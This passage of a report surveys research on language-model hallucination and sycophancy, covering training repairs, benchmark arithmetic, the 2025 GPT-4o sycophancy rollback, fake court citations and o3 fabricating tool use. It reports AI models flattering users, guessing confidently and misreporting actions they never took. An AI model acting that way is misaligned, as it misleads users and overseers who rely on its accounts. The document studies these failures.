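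Combining retrieval with the three-way reward worked better than either alone for Llama, giving 44.4% correct answers and 18.8% false ones. For Qwen, adding retrieval to the reward raised accuracy from 18.6% to 37.6%, but false answers also rose slightly, to 14.6%.

The remaining errors can also be confident. *CalibraRL* (2026), a study of training for retrieval systems, measured a calibration error of 0.318 and found many wrong answers with a confidence above 0.8. It proposes basing the reward for each abstention on how often the model's other attempts at the same question succeed, so that the model does not learn to decline questions it can answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that search cannot bring accuracy to 100%, because some answers, such as a private person's unlisted birthday, are not available.

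### Training against agreement

Neither abstention training nor retrieval addresses a model that can give the correct birthday but changes its answer to agree with the user. Consistency training addresses this more directly by rewarding a model for giving the same answer whether or not the prompt contains the user's opinion. Developers can also train models on synthetic examples in which the user's stated opinion has no bearing on the correct answer.

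Both approaches risk teaching a model to disregard users who are right. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the final Tülu 3 model accepted 72% of false rebuttals and 85% of true ones. A repair that made it half as likely to accept any rebuttal would cut the first figure to 36%, but also the second to about 43%. Readers need both figures to tell whether a repair has improved the model's judgement or only made it less likely to change its answers.

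Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested two ways to stop a model from learning sycophancy when the fine-tuning data contain it. Inoculation prompting includes an instruction to be sycophantic in the training examples. The instruction already makes flattering text likely, so the model's parameters have less to learn from the examples. Preventative steering adds the persona vector for sycophancy to the model's activations during training. Both the instruction and the vector are removed after training.

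They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on sycophantic replies, and another model rated the results from 0 to 100:

| Protection during fine-tuning | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| None | 94.1 |
| One inoculation prompt, average of nine | 5.6 |
| Inoculation prompts drawn at random from a set of three | 41.1 |
| Preventative steering | 56.2 |

The protection also keeps the model from learning harmless habits. In a related test, Grant and colleagues fine-tuned the model on malicious replies written entirely in capital letters. Without protection, the model then wrote 99.4% of its letters in capitals. With either method at moderate strength, it picked up only about half of this habit, and settings strong enough to remove nearly all the malice blocked the capitals too. A single inoculation prompt is one of those strong settings, so the prompt behind the score of 5.6 may also block harmless habits.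 A developer who uses this protection while fine-tuning on flattering but accurate replies could lose some of the accuracy.

Inoculation is also better at preventing a trait than removing it. When the model had already learned malice to a score of 34.3, further training with single inoculation prompts lowered the score by only 8.7 points, while steering brought it down to 2.1. Grant and colleagues tested malice, not sycophancy, but their result suggests that inoculation alone would do little for a chatbot that already flatters. Shapira and colleagues' proposed penalty has the same limit.

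The same methods gave weaker protection against a learned habit of hallucinating. Steering lowered the score only from 99.3 to 86.0 in Qwen2.5-7B and had almost no effect in Qwen3-4B. Inoculation lowered the Qwen3-4B score from 99.2 to 56.3.

These scores are based on replies to open-ended questions. They don't measure whether a protected model keeps a correct answer when a user objects, or whether it still accepts a valid correction.

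### Repairs that keep random sampling

The models trained in these trials all still generate text by choosing one token at a time from their own distributions. Grant and colleagues sampled ten replies to each question at a temperature of 1, and He and colleagues averaged their results over repeated random samples. False answers and flattery therefore decreased even though the models were still sampling randomly. Retrieval, selective upweighting and limits on activations also leave the sampling in place.

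Semantic entropy and the consistency check depend on random sampling, because greedy decoding would normally produce the same answer on every attempt. Unlike all of these methods, validation against a database uses an outside record to determine which answers reach the user.

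## What deployed systems show

The repair trials used fairly small models whose training the researchers controlled. Most people use larger models whose developers publish little about their training. These models also generate text by choosing tokens from a learned distribution, so comparing them is a rough test of whether that procedure determines how often a model hallucinates or gives sycophantic answers.

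### How Artificial Analysis counts a hallucination

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, runs a benchmark of factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. Version 1.1, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions for it, with one attempt at each and no tools such as web search.

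A response can be correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The benchmark defines its hallucination rate as:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate's denominator excludes correct answers, so it measures how often a model answered wrongly when it did not answer correctly, rather than the share of its answers that are wrong. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and declines 25. Its hallucination rate is 50%, although only a third of the answers it gave were wrong. If the next version learns the answers to 20 of the questions the first one declined, it gets 70 right, 25 wrong and declines 5. Its rate rises to 83%, although it gives the same number of wrong answers.

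The benchmark also reports a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Abstentions and partial answers count as zero.

### How a model can lead on accuracy and still guess

At the start of November 2026, a different model led each measure on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Carbon had the best net score, at 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Fable 5.1 at 46.

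Fable 5.1's net score is 22 points below its accuracy, so it answered about 22% of questions wrongly. It failed to give the right answer to 32% of questions, so its hallucination rate is about 69% (22/32). By the same arithmetic, Carbon answered about 59% of questions correctly and only about 5% wrongly.

The table adds four earlier models. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 come from Jackson and colleagues, and Artificial Analysis published those for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in spring 2026. The columns for false answers and for questions declined or partly answered are derived from the published scores. The last column leaves out partial answers.

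| Model | Questions | Correct | False | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | False, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | Original | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Original | 55% | 23% | 23% | 50% | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Version 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |
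| Gemini 4 Carbon | Version 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest hallucination rate in the table, but its answers were false less often than those of GPT-5 or Grok 4. It had learned more of the facts, and it usually guessed when it hadn't learned one.

Some of a model's accuracy can come from guessing. If a model knows 60 answers out of 100 and guesses the other 40 with a one-in-five chance of being right, it scores about 68%. A model with the same knowledge that declines those 40 scores 60%. These scores don't separate knowledge from lucky guesses, so Fable 5.1 may well have learned more than Carbon too.

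### Checking and updating the figures of spring 2026

The three hallucination rates that circulated in spring 2026 are accurate. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, all on the original questions. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor*, a secondary report, repeats these rates but wrongly claims that GPT-5.5 gave 1.51 false answers for every correct one. That figure is 86 divided by 57, the percentage of all questions that GPT-5.5 got right, but the 86% applies only to the other 43%. GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions falsely, which is about 0.65 false answers for every correct one.

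Live in the Future also calls GPT-5.5 the clearest confirmation yet of Kalai and colleagues' argument that grading on accuracy rewards guessing. The result fits their argument but doesn't test it, because nobody trained GPT-5.5 under two grading schemes. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had almost the same accuracy and gave far fewer false answers, so high accuracy didn't require that much guessing.

OpenAI's models have changed a good deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the rate on the original questions was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Astra's accuracy was also 4 points higher. Together, these changes reduced false answers as a share of all questions by more than 40%. Declining to answer more often would not by itself have raised accuracy.

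The trend is less clear for Anthropic's models. Fable 5.1's rate of about 69% is well above Opus 4.7's 36%, but the two are from different model lines and were tested on different questions. For Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting, the published scores imply a rate of at most about 55%.

### What the differences between models show

Artificial Analysis runs reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6 and other models at 0, unless a developer recommends another setting. Temperature had only small effects in Roig's tests, so these settings are unlikely to explain rates as far apart as 4% and 92%. Models that all choose one token at a time therefore differ widely in how often they assert something false, and the sampling procedure doesn't determine the rate.

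Differences in knowledge don't fully explain the gap either. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had equal accuracy, but GPT-5 gave false answers to about 10% more of the questions. Accuracy probably depends heavily on size, and Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4's lead on accuracy at the benchmark's launch came partly from its reported 3 trillion parameters. How often a model guesses seems to vary separately. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* recorded the lowest hallucination rate on the original questions, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model of that size can't have learned many of the answers, so it must have declined nearly all the questions it couldn't answer.

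These comparisons don't show what caused the differences. Gemini 4 Argon might hallucinate less because Google rewarded abstention, used better data, or added software that checks several attempts before releasing an answer. A controlled trial such as TruthRL, where researchers changed only the reward, is much better evidence about causes. It can also be unclear which model is being tested. The Claude entries are labeled "Default Fallback", which suggests that a second model handles some requests.

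The variation also doesn't show that a useful model could reach zero. Argon's net score is not among the three highest, so its accuracy must be below 50%, compared with Fable 5.1's 68%. Some of Argon's 4% may not be hallucinations, since a language model wrote the questions and some of the expected answers may be wrong. Even a model that gave no false answers to 3,000 questions could still have a true error rate of about one in a thousand.

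There is little sign that developers have trained their models on the published questions. Artificial Analysis compared public and private questions across 86 models and found an average difference in net score of only 0.2 points. The leaderboard has had odd entries, though. In March 2026, it listed Claude 4.1 Opus with a hallucination rate of 0%, down from 48% at the benchmark's launch four months earlier. A listing error or a different way of running the model seems more likely than the model having stopped hallucinating.

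The company's overall index now gives accuracy on the benchmark a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. Under these weights, a model with 60% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate gains from one more guess only if the guess is more than about 77% likely to be right. Unlike a ranking based on accuracy alone, this index gives developers who compete for a high place on it a reason to discourage guessing.

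### Developers' own measurements

Developers run their own tests and choose which results to publish. In 2025, OpenAI reported results on PersonQA, its in-house test of what models have learned about people:

| Model | Questions with a hallucinated response |
|---|---|
| o3-mini | 14.8% |
| o1 | 16% |
| o3 | 33% |
| o4-mini | 48% |

The newer models, o3 and o4-mini, did worse than the two before them. OpenAI said that they make more claims overall, both true and false. Developers can influence how readily a model makes claims through training. These percentages are shares of all questions, so they are closer to the "False" column in the earlier table than to Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate. Comparing o3's 33% with GPT-5.5's 86% would therefore greatly overstate the difference.

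Developers can also revise their figures. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and had changed several of the evaluation results in the announcement by the next evening. There can be good reasons for a correction, but two people who quote the same announcement a day apart may give different numbers, so a developer's figure needs a date as well as a source.

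Unlike outside testers, a developer can see what changed between two versions of a model. OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of such changes after it released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o to the public.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users soon noticed flattery that Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) calls over the top. The model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

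The update combined several changes to post-training, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable replies.

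Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Suppose, for illustration, that the combined reward favors a candid reply over a flattering one by 1 point, and three changes each reduce this advantage by 0.4. Any one change leaves candor ahead by 0.6 points, but all three together put flattery ahead by 0.2. In Shapira and colleagues' account of preference optimization, training then increases flattery instead of reducing it. OpenAI did not publish its actual reward weights, so outsiders can't check how close the balance was.

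OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before release. The model did well on the company's standard tests of math, coding and chat quality, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about tone and style. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and decided to release it because of their response.

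That trial was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI judges such trials by ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the new reward signal also came from ratings. If people give flattering replies a thumbs-up, flattery raises both the reward during training and the score in the trial. An independent check would have needed questions with known answers, or judges who weren't the people being flattered.

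By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behavior was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede each conversation, which it says reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

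OpenAI reported no change in how GPT-4o generates text. Sycophancy rose after new post-training and fell when the company restored the old parameters, within a week and in the same product. This is good evidence that post-training can strongly affect sycophancy in a deployed system, consistent with the studies of published checkpoints. The change to the system prompt is separate evidence, because it changed the text the model was conditioned on but not its parameters.

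The episode can't show which of the changes made the model more sycophantic, because OpenAI reversed them all at once. OpenAI also gives no measurements of sycophancy before, during or after the update, so the size of the effect is unknown. The rollback returned the model to its earlier level of sycophancy, which is also unknown, and OpenAI's staff had already been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioral problems block a release even when user trials go well. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds a commitment to refine the company's training methods and system prompts.

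### Invented citations in court filings

Court records provide evidence of fabrication in ordinary use because judges and opposing lawyers look up the cases that a filing cites. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on material invented by generative AI. Most involve fake citations, but some involve other invented arguments. Charlotin usually leaves out cases where there was only an accusation, though he includes some where AI use was alleged and never confirmed. The database does not try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

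The database held 206 cases in July 2025, when Charlotin told NPR that new ones were "popping up every day" (MPR News, 2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill's guide to the database. The total grew more than tenfold in fifteen months, by an average of about four cases a day.

The increase doesn't show that models fabricate more often, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI over the same period. If that number grew twentyfold while the share containing fake citations halved, the number of cases would still rise tenfold. Courts may also have become better at noticing fakes, and more people may have reported cases to Charlotin. However, he suspects that "many, many, many more" cases go uncounted.

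A case enters the database only when a model invents a citation, someone files it without checking, and a court finds the error and writes about it. Lawyers who look up every citation never appear in the data, even if the model invents just as many for them. The database therefore shows that fabrication persists in use and has consequences, but it can't be used to rank models or measure the effect of a new one.

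Like invented academic references, invented cases don't fit the singleton theorem well, because a published decision usually appears in several databases and in later decisions that cite it. The request itself may encourage fabrication. If a user asks for three precedents that support an argument and only one exists, an honest answer can't fully meet the request. In Niimi's experiment with journal articles, models altered real papers to satisfy a similar requirement.

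Legal research tools that retrieve real documents reduce the need to recall citations, but they still produce errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. Unlike Charlotin's count, these figures are rates, though the tools may have changed since the study. The library also mentions a new court rule that adds an external check by requiring filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited.

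### Reports of actions that never happened

In 2025, Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, tested o3 and found evidence that it tends to make up actions it supposedly took while working out an answer. This meets the definition of fabrication even when the final answer is right. For example, a model might give the correct average of a list of numbers and add that it ran a program to check, although it had no way to run programs.

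Missing knowledge is a less convincing explanation for these false reports than for wrong birthdays. The model's context normally includes its tool calls and their results, so it has the information needed for a truthful report. Training text may contribute, because people who describe a calculation in writing have usually done it, and a model fitted to their reports can reproduce the description without doing the calculation. Rewards may also contribute if they depend only on the final answer, because a false account of the method would not lower the reward. No controlled trial on o3 supports either explanation, and the model's training data and rewards are not public.

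The finding that o3 has this tendency also doesn't establish how often it occurs in ordinary use. To measure that, a tester would need to take a representative set of conversations and count both the actions the model reported and those it took. Software that runs a model can record every tool call, so it could make the second count automatically and flag any reported calculation that has no matching entry. This check would not need a database of facts about the world, because the record comes from the system's own operation.
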